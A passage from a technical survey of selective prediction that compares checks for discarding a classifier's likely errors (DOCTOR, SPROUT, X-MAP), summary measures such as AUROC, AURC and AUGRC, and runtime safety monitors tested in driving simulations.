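This explanation of the IMDb gap is inferred, because the appendix covers only CIFAR-10, and it may be incomplete. Granese and colleagues state a rule for their main experiments that puts neighbouring thresholds one ten-thousandth apart for every score. Close to full confidence, that spacing is about equally fine for the second version of DOCTOR and for the largest probability, yet their IMDb losses were 54.4% and 61.7%. Rerunning the test with every observed score as a threshold would show how much of the gap comes from the spacing. Until then, the three IMDb rows are no evidence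 that DOCTOR beats the simpler score. Since finer grids lowered the losses on CIFAR-10, the lower IMDb figure is probably closer to the truth, and even that may be too high.

### Checks that compare several classifiers

A check can also use information from outside the classifier. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents a check called SPROUT that combines up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure. Some use only the classifier's probabilities. Others depend on how unusual the input is, or on whether other classifiers give the same answer. A second classifier uses all the measures to decide whether to keep or discard the prediction.

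For data in tables, such as network traffic records or hard-drive readings, this second classifier is a set of 30 decision trees that vote. The researchers trained it on more than 13 million predictions made by nine types of classifier on 26 data sets, then tested it on five other data sets. They repeated this with five divisions of the data. Measures of agreement with other classifiers accounted for about 87% of the weight in its decisions.

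Khokhar and colleagues describe their results with three probabilities, each a fraction of all inputs: the base error rate e, the undetected-error rate u, and the fraction discarded d. These are enough to recover both shares. The check removed e − u errors per input, so the rest of the discards, d − (e − u), must have been correct predictions. Hence:

- share of errors caught = (e − u) ÷ e
- share of correct predictions lost = (d − e + u) ÷ (1 − e)

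The best result came from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on SDN20, a data set of network traffic that includes attacks. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT discarded 22.64%, including every error, so it discarded only about one correct prediction per 10,000 inputs, or 0.01% of all correct predictions. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03%.

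This is far better than any result in the DOCTOR table, but the comparison favours SPROUT. Logistic regression made errors on more than a fifth of the inputs, and SPROUT checked it against boosted decision trees, which Khokhar and colleagues call a notoriously good classifier. A user who can run boosted trees for the check could also use them to make the predictions. Comparing logistic regression plus SPROUT with the strongest classifier inside SPROUT, using a threshold on that classifier's own score, would be more informative.

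On Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, SPROUT caught 80% of the errors made by AlexNet, an older image network, reducing them from 16.69% of inputs to 3.28%. The fraction of inputs discarded appears only as a bar in a chart, so the exact share of correct predictions lost can't be calculated. SPROUT must have discarded at least 13.41% of inputs to remove those errors. Each additional percentage point discarded means losing another 1.2% of the correct predictions. If it discarded 20% of inputs, for example, it would lose 7.9% of the correct predictions.

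For TabNet, a neural network for tables, on a network-attack data set called UNSW-NB15, the chart's bars for discards and original errors are the same height, but many errors remained. By the same arithmetic, when d equals e, the number of correct predictions lost equals the number of errors that remain. Khokhar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these discards were unnecessary.

These calculations use the paper's definitions, but the paper's code sample does not. It divides the number of correct predictions kept by a count of only some of the predictions, and it subtracts a percentage from a fraction. The SDN20 figures are consistent with the definitions, but anyone who reuses the sample to evaluate a check should correct it first. The journal released the paper as an unedited manuscript.

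SPROUT caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 with what the researchers call a reasonable number of discards, but only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and of facial expressions. It also did worse with classifiers that learn without labelled examples, where the checking classifiers had no labels either. SPROUT made classification about four times slower for ordinary classifiers on tables, and about five times slower for images and for classifiers trained without labels. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that users with tight time limits leave out the slowest measures and accept a weaker check.

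### Restoring predictions that a check discarded wrongly

If a check discards too many correct predictions, a second check can restore the discarded predictions that look correct. *X-MAP* tests this on a classifier that separates spam and phishing from legitimate text messages and emails. The method calculates how strongly each word or other feature pushed the classifier towards its answer, and groups these features into ten topics. It then compares a message's mix of topics with the average mix for correctly classified messages that got the same label, and treats a large difference as a sign of error.

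In the restoration test, a first check used the classifier's probabilities to discard predictions, with its threshold set to catch 95% of errors. A second check then reviewed everything the first had discarded. The counts below are for the basic version of the topic comparison. The totals and the last column are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Classifier | Correct predictions restored | Errors let back in | Share of errors still caught |
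|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 903 of 957 | 78 of 506 | about 80% |
| Support vector machine | 2,631 of 3,055 | 100 of 188 | about 44% |
| Naive Bayes | 3,038 of 3,204 | 214 of 281 | about 23% |

The counts do not support the paper's conclusion that the method improves coverage without compromising reliability. The paper describes the number of errors let back in as moderate, but with naive Bayes, a simple probability model, the combined system catches fewer than a quarter of the errors, down from 95%.

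The paper's own summary measure doesn't show this, because it subtracts the errors let back in from the correct predictions restored, which gives the two equal weight. For naive Bayes the result is 2,824 "correct fixes". Restoring those messages avoids 3,252 discards but adds 214 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error does less than about 15 times as much harm as a discard. The limit is about 13 times for logistic regression and 27 for the support vector machine.

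Lowering the threshold of the first check would also restore correct predictions and let errors back in. A fair test would therefore compare the two checks together with the first check alone, its threshold set to catch the same 80%, 44% or 23% of errors. *X-MAP* does not report this comparison, so the benefit of the second check is unknown.

*X-MAP* also tested the topic comparison on its own. With logistic regression, the comparison's most successful version lost 8.9% of correct predictions among messages labelled as spam while catching 95% of errors, which was better than the probability-based checks. The probability-based checks tended to do better on messages labelled as legitimate.

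The results became erratic when restricted to messages that the first check had wrongly discarded. For logistic regression and the legitimate label, two of the eight versions lost 100% of correct predictions, and the other six lost between 36% and 94%. The paper attributes this to the small number of errors in these subsets and advises against treating the figures as reliable operating points. The 95% target makes the problem worse. With fewer than 20 errors, it requires catching all of them, so a single error that closely resembles a correct prediction can determine the result.

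### Missing options and language models

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, published in October 2026, tests whether models notice that the right option is missing. The contrast between Laya and Jev described earlier comes from its exploratory stage, in which the models had to choose the type of answer that each question called for. Jev made no wrongful rejections in 109 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.4%. Of the 91 questions that both models answered correctly when they had the full list of options, Laya still rejected 69.2% when the right option was present, so its rejections were not just sensible doubt about hard questions.

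For the main stage, the researchers used new texts, reworded the "none of these" option and added a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They instructed Qwen to act as a classifier and return only the name of one option. Each cell below shows the share of requests that the model rejected when the right option was missing, followed by the share it rejected when the right option was present.

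| Texts | Options | Laya | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, by topic | 3 | 94.2% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 3.3% | 69.2% / 2.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries, by subject | 13 | 84.8% / 29.0% | 82.4% / 1.9% | 25.0% / 0.2% |
| Short messages, by emotion | 5 | 66.9% / 45.8% | 53.0% / 25.3% | 34.9% / 20.5% |
| Questions, by type of answer | 5 | 100% / 90.7% | 40.0% / 1.3% | 0.7% / 0.0% |

Qwen rarely rejected a request it could have answered, except on the emotion task, but it also missed most cases where the right option was absent. On encyclopedia entries, it chose the right category 96.9% of the time when that category was available, but usually picked a wrong one when it was not. High accuracy on answerable requests therefore did not mean that the model would notice an unanswerable one.

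The second figure in each cell counts every rejection of an answerable request, including requests the model would have got wrong, so it differs from the share of correct predictions lost. The first figure leaves out wrong answers to answerable requests. When the right emotion was on the list, Qwen still chose a wrong one for 31.9% of messages. A check that rejected every request with the right option missing could still accept all of these mistakes.

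Another test used requests to a virtual assistant. A search program picked the two, five or ten most likely intents from a list of 150, and the model then chose one or rejected the request. A request was answerable if its intent was among the options. When the number of options rose from two to ten, Qwen's rejection rate fell from 85% to 63% for requests the assistant did not support and from 6.3% to 2.4% for answerable ones. Laya's rose from 83% to 99% for unsupported requests and from 15.2% to 48.8% for answerable ones. Changing the number of options also changes which requests count as answerable, so the number itself may not be the only cause of these differences.

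The names of the options also mattered. When the researchers replaced the encyclopedia category names with neutral codes but kept the descriptions, the share of missing options that Qwen detected fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrongful rejections did not change. The 31-point estimate comes from only 18 texts and has a margin of roughly 20 points either way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a small model from 2024, and newer language models may behave quite differently. Qwen returned only a choice, without a score, so each setting gives one detection rate and one wrongful rejection rate, and a user cannot trade one for the other by moving a threshold.

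### What a test set cannot show about deployment

A result "at 95% of errors caught" uses a threshold that the researchers found with the test set's labels. An operator has no labels for future inputs and must set the threshold on labelled data collected earlier. Granese and colleagues call this the most important remaining obstacle for DOCTOR, because collecting the extra labelled data can be too expensive. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, finding 500 errors to set the threshold would take about 50,000 labelled inputs.

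A threshold that works on one kind of data can fail badly on another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* measured this for Laya and Jev by choosing thresholds on one task, with a limit of 5% on wrongful rejections, and applying them to the others. For each model, six of the twelve transfers exceeded the limit. Jev's threshold from the encyclopedia task rejected 69.3% of answerable requests on the emotion task. With the threshold from the emotion task, Jev rejected nothing on any task. Choosing a new threshold for each task helped, but both models still exceeded the limit on new encyclopedia entries, at 6.0% for Laya and 7.1% for Jev.

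The share of correct predictions lost also depends on which errors occur. Granese and colleagues mixed the CIFAR-100 test images with photographs from an unrelated collection, on which every prediction was wrong. When DOCTOR caught 95% of errors, it lost 40.6% of correct predictions without these photographs, 46.9% when they made up a fifth of all errors, and 58.3% when they made up half. The classifier and its correct predictions were the same throughout. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of mixture slightly reduced the loss. A loss measured on a test set applies to that set's mixture of errors, which may differ from the mixture in deployment.

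Researchers often change the mix of categories on purpose. *X-MAP* used a language model to even out the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and the typed-decision benchmark drew roughly equal numbers of texts from each category. Both steps make rare categories easier to study, but a real inbox doesn't have equal numbers of each category or contain messages written for a test. If one category is harder to check than another, how often it appears affects both the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions lost across the whole system.

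The labels themselves can be doubtful when categories overlap, as emotions do. Removing the reference label may leave another acceptable answer on the list, and a model that picks it counts as having missed an error. Similarly, a check can be marked wrong for keeping a prediction that a second annotator would have accepted. Test sets also don't include what happens after a prediction is discarded, so discarding a correct prediction for a photograph of a truck counts the same whether a person would have identified the truck in a second or a vehicle would have had to brake.

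## Comparisons of summary measures: when one number changes the verdict

A benchmark result at 95% of errors caught describes a check at one threshold. To compare checks more generally, researchers condense each check's results into a single number. Several such measures are in common use, and which check ranks higher can depend on the measure, because each gives a different weight to confident errors, lost correct predictions and the classifier's accuracy.

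### Classification quality and rejection quality

Condessa and colleagues proposed two measures for a check that runs at one threshold. The first, classification quality, is the fraction of decisions to keep or discard that are right. By this measure, the check in the running example does worse than no check at all. Classification quality gives lost correct predictions and surviving errors equal weight. This is appropriate when a discard costs half as much as an error (a cost ratio λ of 50%), because discarding a wrong prediction then saves half the cost of an error and discarding a correct one adds the same amount. Choosing the check with the highest classification quality is therefore right when λ is 50%, but it is the wrong way to choose when λ is 2%, as in the earlier example of a missed tumour.

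Rejection quality compares the ratio of wrong to correct predictions among the discards with the same ratio among all predictions. The example has 475 wrong and 1,700 correct discards, a ratio of 0.28, while the ratio for all predictions is 500 to 9,500, or 0.053. Dividing the first by the second gives 5.3. Regrouping the four counts shows what this number is:

(wrong discarded ÷ correct discarded) ÷ (all wrong ÷ all correct) = (wrong discarded ÷ all wrong) ÷ (correct discarded ÷ all correct) = c ÷ l

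Rejection quality is the share of errors caught divided by the share of correct predictions lost, here 95% ÷ 17.9%, or about 5.3. Discarding predictions at random scores 1, whatever the base error rate. The ratio doesn't show how many errors the check catches. A check that catches 10% of errors and loses 1% of correct predictions scores 10, nearly twice the example's score, but misses 450 of the 500 errors. A check that discards a single wrong prediction and nothing else has an infinite score, as Condessa and colleagues acknowledge.

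They also list three cases in which one check beats another at any cost ratio up to 100%. If both discard the same number of predictions, the one that keeps more correct predictions is better. If both keep the same number of correct predictions, the one that discards more is better, because its extra discards are all errors. If both let the same number of errors through, the one that discards fewer predictions is better. When none of these applies and neither check is better on both shares, which one is better depends on the costs.

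### AUROC

As a check's threshold rises, the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions lost both go from 0% to 100%. Plotting the first against the second gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

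Granese and colleagues report an AUROC of 94% for the CIFAR-10 check in the running example. The 500 wrong and 9,500 correct predictions form 4.75 million pairs, and in about 285,000 of them the check ranks the correct prediction as more suspect than the wrong one. The AUROC has to be computed from the full ranking, because catching 95% of errors while losing 17.9% of correct predictions is compatible with any AUROC from 78% to 99%.

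Nor does AUROC determine the operating point. Consider two imaginary checks on the same 10,000 predictions:

- Check A gives all 500 errors scores that are higher than those of 6% of the correct predictions and lower than those of the other 94%.
- Check B ranks 450 errors below every correct prediction, but ranks the other 50 above 60% of the correct predictions.

Checks A and B both have an AUROC of 94%. To catch 95% of errors, check A loses 6% of correct predictions and check B loses 60%. To catch 90%, check A still loses 6%, but check B loses none.

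AUROC also ignores the classifier's accuracy, which matters when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate how likely a prediction is to be right, with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. The averaging also makes the predictions more accurate. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But each method was tested on its own classifier's errors, and a classifier can get a higher AUROC by making additional errors that are easy to detect. When Jaeger and colleagues took accuracy into account, Monte Carlo dropout did better on both datasets.

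### One label for two quantities

Many papers report the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". What this means depends on which predictions count as positive.

The meaning of "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" depends on which case is counted as positive. If errors are positive, it is the share of correct predictions lost when the check catches 95% of errors, which is 17.9% in the running example. If correct predictions are positive, it is the share of errors missed when the check keeps 95% of correct predictions. That share can't be calculated from the running example, which has only one operating point.

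The two readings can reverse a comparison:

| "False positive rate at 95% true positive rate" | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors count as positive | 6% | 60% |
| Correct predictions count as positive | 100% | 10% |

Check A looks far better in the top row but useless in the bottom row, because it discards no errors when the threshold is set to lose only 5% of correct predictions.

Papers differ on whether correct or incorrect predictions count as positives. The basic definitions in Jaeger and colleagues' appendix count a kept correct prediction as a true positive, whereas *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, treats an incorrect prediction as the positive case. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does change average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Jaeger and colleagues warn that average precision tends to be high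 when correct predictions are the positives, because there are so many of them. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) and Corbière and colleagues (2019) for the version with errors as positives. That version has the opposite weakness, as it typically gives its best scores early in a classifier's training, when errors are plentiful. Readers therefore need to check what a paper counted as positive before comparing its figures with another paper's.

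### AURC and its excess version

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a measure that would let separate research fields compare their methods. They set three requirements for an evaluation. It should use a single score that works for any check and accounts for the check's effect on the classifier. It should cover varied sources of error, such as new cameras or damaged images. It should test whether a check finds the classifier's actual errors rather than unusual inputs. They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the single score.

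AURC is the average of the error rates among the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, up to all N predictions, ranked from most to least confident. A lower AURC is better. In the running example, random scores would give about 0.05, the base error rate. A perfect ranking would give (1 − a) + a·ln a, where a is the accuracy, or about 0.0013. The example's actual AURC depends on the rank of every error, so it cannot be computed from the four cells alone.

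The drawback is the weight that AURC gives to confident errors. An error at rank t counts in every error rate from the top t onwards, and the early rates have small denominators. Its total contribution is

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

With 10,000 predictions, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds 0.00098 to AURC, which is 14 times as much as an error in the middle and 190 times as much as one at rank 9,500. Jaeger and colleagues tested twelve scores with a conventional image network on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test photographs, and the best and worst average AURC differed by only 0.0012. One mislabelled photograph at the top of the ranking could account for most of a gap that size.

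The excess version, e-AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. This is meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy and leave only the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues point to earlier work showing that it doesn't. For example, random scores have an e-AURC of −a·ln a, where a is the accuracy. This is 0.049 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.010 for one with 99%, so the second classifier's score is about five times better even though both rankings are random.

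### AUGRC

In 2024, Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger and two others who had earlier recommended AURC, proposed a replacement. They objected that the error rate among kept predictions covers only cases that have passed the check, so averaging it over thresholds mixes rates for different groups of cases. Their replacement, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), is the average undetected-error rate over all levels of coverage from 0 to 100%. This average is easy to interpret because the undetected-error rate always refers to all inputs.

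AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a. To see why, draw two predictions at random and set the threshold at the score of the first. Because the first is equally likely to have any rank, every level of coverage is equally likely. AUGRC is then the probability that the second prediction is wrong and still passes. This can happen in two ways:

- Both predictions are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², and the second has the higher score, which happens half the time.
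- The first is correct and the second wrong, with probability a·(1 − a), and the wrong one has the higher score, with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

(Traub and colleagues' verbal description of the formula leaves out the order of the two draws, so the probability they describe is twice the AUGRC. The formula itself is right.)

In the running example, AUGRC is 0.06 × 0.0475 + 0.00125, or 0.0041. This means that an average of 41 errors per 10,000 inputs would get through across all levels of coverage. The average would be 12.5 with a perfect ranking and 250 with random scores.

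Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds. It should respond to both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking. Improving one while the other stays fixed should always improve the measure. The effect of the ranking should be easy to interpret, as it is with AUROC. The measure should also work with any confidence score, and with definitions of error other than right or wrong. In their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. They give a small example in which AURC improves even though accuracy and AUROC both get worse.

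They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six data sets. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data 500 times, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. One score came from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier to hold back part of a bet when it is unsure. On CIFAR-10, this score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. In one comparison on that data set, it had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC because of a handful of high-confidence errors among its 446. The photographs that led to the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

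The changed rankings show that the choice of measure matters in practice, but not which measure is right. The argument for that rests on the five requirements. As the imaginary checks illustrate, someone who cares mainly about confident errors, which are the hardest for a threshold to stop, could reasonably reject treating all misranked pairs equally.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 94% | 94% |
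| AUGRC | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| AURC | 0.0043 | 0.0058 |
| Excess AURC | 0.0030 | 0.0046 |
| Correct predictions lost at 90% of errors caught | 6% | 0% |
| Correct predictions lost at 95% of errors caught | 6% | 60% |

Check B has a worse AURC because of its 50 confident errors. This agrees with the result at 95% of errors caught and disagrees with the result at 90%. AURC cannot replace either figure, because a 95% target lets the 25 most confident errors pass regardless of how confident they are, while AURC gives those errors the greatest weight.

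For checks on the same classifier, its accuracy a is fixed, and AUGRC ranks them in exactly the same order as AUROC. An engineer choosing a check for a classifier already in service can therefore rank the candidates by AUROC alone. The two rankings can differ only when the classifiers differ in accuracy.

Granese and colleagues' check, for example, had an AUROC of 94% on CIFAR-10 and 92.3% on SVHN, where the classifier was slightly more accurate.

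| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 96% |
| AUROC | 94% | 92.3% |
| AUGRC | 0.0041 | 0.0038 |
| Correct predictions lost at 95% of errors caught | 17.9% | 38.6% |

The SVHN system has a slightly better AUGRC, even though its loss is much larger when 95% of errors are caught. The published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, and a half-point change in either direction could reverse the order of the two AUGRC values, so they are best treated as a tie, which still doesn't reflect the difference in losses.

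### Estimates from a limited sample

Published values of AURC and AUGRC also depend on details of the calculation. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the AURC for unlimited data. Each error then has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of predictions with an equal or lower score. The weights average 1 but grow without limit for the most confident errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) builds on this result and compares the weights with those in a known method for training classifiers.

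A real test set can only estimate G. Zhou and colleagues analyse two ways of estimating the weights and prove that both are generally biased but approach the true values as the sample grows. The two estimates differ most for the most confident predictions, where errors add most to AURC. For the most confident of 10,000 predictions, the usual method gives a weight of 9.79 and the alternative gives 9.21.

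AUGRC has a smaller problem of the same kind. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that two common ways of adding up the area differ by the error rate divided by twice the number of inputs. The difference is 0.0000025 in the running example, which hardly matters. With 100 test inputs it would be 0.00025, enough to change a close comparison between classifiers with different error rates.

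Tied scores can have much larger effects. Neural networks often return probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. Jaeger and colleagues found this with a vision transformer, a type of image network, that was right on 98.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of its largest probability from 85.9% to 94.9% and lowered its AURC from 0.0035 to 0.0010. *ShiftGuard* handles ties by using the error rate expected if the tied predictions were in random order, so the order of the data file cannot affect the result.

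*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) tested two image networks on 917 pictures of cervical cells. Averaging the networks' outputs reduced AURC from 0.0045 for the better network alone to 0.0022, with no significant difference in accuracy. It also raised the highest coverage achievable without error from 18.3% to 72.8%.

The improvement may come from very few images. If all 917 predictions are ranked together, the single network's most confident error is at about rank 169 and adds roughly 0.0018 to AURC, which is most of the gap between the two systems. But the combined system had the lower AURC in all five folds of the cross-validation, which counts against pure chance. AURC also does not distinguish between kinds of error. The combined system missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10, and in screening a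 missed abnormal cell is more dangerous than a false alarm. Albzour and Lam average over a slightly different range of coverage from most papers and state that this makes their values a little larger, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in other papers.

### Averages for development, operating points for deployment

A researcher who develops a new confidence score does not know which thresholds its users will choose. A result at one threshold may make the score look better than it is, either by chance or because the researcher picked the threshold after seeing the results. It may also depend on where a few errors fall in the ranking. Averages reduce these risks because they use the whole ranking. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for this purpose, but they recommend evaluating a specific application at its own threshold. They also suggest a partial AUGRC, limited to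 the relevant levels of coverage, for users who can rule out the rest.

A deployed system uses one threshold at a time, and a high AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, does not guarantee that any single threshold meets the system's requirements. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on the diagnosis of very rare diseases. None put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. Suppose a clinic wants answers for only the 10% of cases in which the model is most confident. Even a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of at most 4.6 ÷ 10, or 46%, because there are no more correct answers to select. Qwen-32B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases, but no confidence score could have raised its accuracy on that 10% of cases to 50%.

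Several recent papers report both an average over coverage levels and results at particular operating points. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, gives AURC along with the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage, and *ShiftGuard* uses four levels of coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* also gives the coverage achieved at a chosen error rate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains that one figure is not enough because a method that does best at 50% to 70% coverage can have a good average and still do worse than another method at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments.

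The clearest evidence that averages can mislead at strict settings comes from Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025). *Reasoning's Razor* tested language models on two tasks, flagging unsafe text and flagging answers that a supplied document did not support. The second task is close to discarding a classifier's suspected errors, because flagging an unsupported answer catches an error and flagging a supported one loses a correct prediction. The paper tested each model both with and without written reasoning before its verdict.

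Reasoning generally raised accuracy and AUROC. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless texts, a model trained for safety detection caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. When harmless texts score as high as the most confident correct detections, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also misses many unsafe texts.

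The same study shows that two similar rankings can perform differently at a strict threshold. The researchers asked a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and compared this with the probability it gave to its answer. The two scores ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But when the model answered without reasoning and at most 1% of harmless texts were flagged, the answer's probability caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average, while the stated number caught 10.0%. On several data sets the stated number caught none. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model using few distinct values, which left no threshold close to the one required.

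Reasoning helped on questions about COVID-19 research, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again with at most 1% of sound answers flagged. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and on the other question sets the average matched or beat the better mode. The study tested a limited set of models from 2025 or earlier with fixed instructions, so the size of the effect may differ in newer systems. A developer who had chosen between the modes by accuracy or AUROC would still have picked the worse safety detector for a service that must block no more than 1% of harmless requests.

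## Tests of runtime monitors in vehicles, aircraft and other systems

Summary measures and operating points are based on counts of predictions, but the harm in a vehicle or an aircraft depends on what the machine does after a wrong prediction or a discarded one. Engineers therefore also test runtime monitors as parts of a whole system.

### Why engineers prefer a missing output to a wrong one

A wrong output from a classifier looks just like a correct one, so the receiving software treats it the same way, and the vehicle may already have acted by the time the mistake shows. A missing output is easier to detect. If no output arrives within a set time, the software can start a response that engineers prepared in advance. Designers of safety-critical systems have therefore long paired unreliable components with a second component that blocks doubtful results. They call the resulting failure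 an omission.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, applies this principle to machine learning. Most of them work in the University of Florence group that also built SPROUT. A fail-controlled classifier combines a classifier with a check that can withhold its predictions, so it gives a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Ideally, it would withhold every wrong prediction and no correct ones.

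The check can examine the input before classification, the output probabilities afterwards, or both. It can also be part of the classifier, or time the classification and reject answers that come unusually fast or slowly. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues published a longer version in 2025 that adds four designs combining several classifiers. They recommend checking the input if the system can tolerate many omissions. If accuracy matters most, they prefer recovery blocks, an established design in which a backup takes over when the first result fails a test.

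The earlier version reports tests on data in tables. The two shares follow from its published error and omission rates.

| Data | Classifier | Check | Base error rate | Errors caught | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | Random forest | Input and output | 12.3% | 82% | 16% |
| Control-system failures | Boosted trees | Input | 12.6% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Network intrusions | Logistic regression | Probability below 0.8 | 24.5% | 93% | 52% |
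| Control-system failures | Logistic regression | Probability below 0.8 | 15.0% | 12% | 4.5% |

The check in the second row was nearly perfect, but the test was unusual. The researchers had removed one type of failure from the classifier's training data, and unfamiliar cases made up 12% of the test data. This is close to the base error rate, so most of the errors probably came from that type of failure. The check was a decision tree, which learns from labelled examples, so its success depends on which unfamiliar cases it saw in training. The last two rows show very different results for the same threshold on the same type of classifier.

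### What happens after a discard

According to Zoppi and colleagues, the response to an omission differs between industries. A car that cannot identify a road sign can wait for a clearer view, look up its position on a map or alert the driver. These responses work if the correct answer arrives early enough for the car to brake or steer. If the doubtful prediction concerns a pedestrian, the car is likely to make an emergency stop.

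Railway components exchange messages in fixed cycles. If a component sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as faulty and enters a safe state, stopping the component. A long series of discards therefore takes the component out of service, while an isolated discard has little effect.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so discarding a prediction is safe only if the aircraft's other systems can keep it flying or land it without that prediction.

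Khokhar and colleagues argue that a system may handle rejections easily. Whether it does depends on how often rejections occur and what they trigger, which the two shares do not measure.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include these consequences. The evaluator first gives each moment of operation a safety score, which is low in a collision, for example, and a mission score for progress towards the system's goal. The safety return of a prediction is the sum of all the safety scores that follow it, and the mission return is the corresponding sum of mission scores. The three measures are averages over all inputs:

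- safety gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it
- residual hazard = safety return with perfect predictions − safety return with the monitor
- availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor.

Nobody can calculate everything that will follow from a prediction, so evaluators use simplified returns. The simplest version gives a safety return of 0 to a wrong prediction that the monitor keeps and 1 to everything else. It gives a mission return of 0 to a correct prediction that the monitor discards and 1 to everything else. With e for the base error rate, c for the share of errors caught and l for the share of correct predictions lost, the measures become:

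- safety gain = e·c
- residual hazard = e·(1 − c), which is the undetected-error rate
- availability cost = (1 − e)·l

Dividing the safety gain by e gives the share of errors caught, and dividing the availability cost by 1 − e gives the share of correct predictions lost. These shares are useful because a monitor can have a positive safety gain even when it does no better than discarding predictions at random. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on CIFAR-10 photographs and brightened copies of them, with a small network that was wrong on about 32% of the images. One monitor used a separate network to look for unusual features. It had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, so it caught 57% of errors and lost 45% of correct predictions. The other monitor used the classifier's own features and had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. It caught 23%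 of errors and lost 23% of correct predictions, the same as discarding at random.

The simple returns treat all errors as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a "stop" sign as "speed limit 30" is much worse than reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20". The simple returns also assume that a discard never affects safety and always sets the mission back by the same amount. When these assumptions fail, the two shares no longer determine the three measures.

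### A braking system judged by frames and by accidents

One of the paper's examples is an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. In each camera image, a network called an object detector draws a box around each pedestrian it recognises. The car brakes if one of these boxes overlaps a danger zone ahead.

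The monitor checks whether the image's contrast has fallen too low and whether the boxes in successive images are consistent. If it finds a problem, the car stops at once. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times, each for 220 frames, with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels.

They scored the same monitor in two ways. The first counted the frames in which the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. The second counted collisions and measured how long the car was moving.

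| | Judged by frames | Judged by accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor was less useful in driving than its frame-by-frame results suggest. Counted by frame, it caught 76% of errors and lost 8.6% of correct predictions. Without the monitor, 15% of runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of those accidents. It also kept the car stationary for 80% of the frames in which the car would otherwise have been moving.

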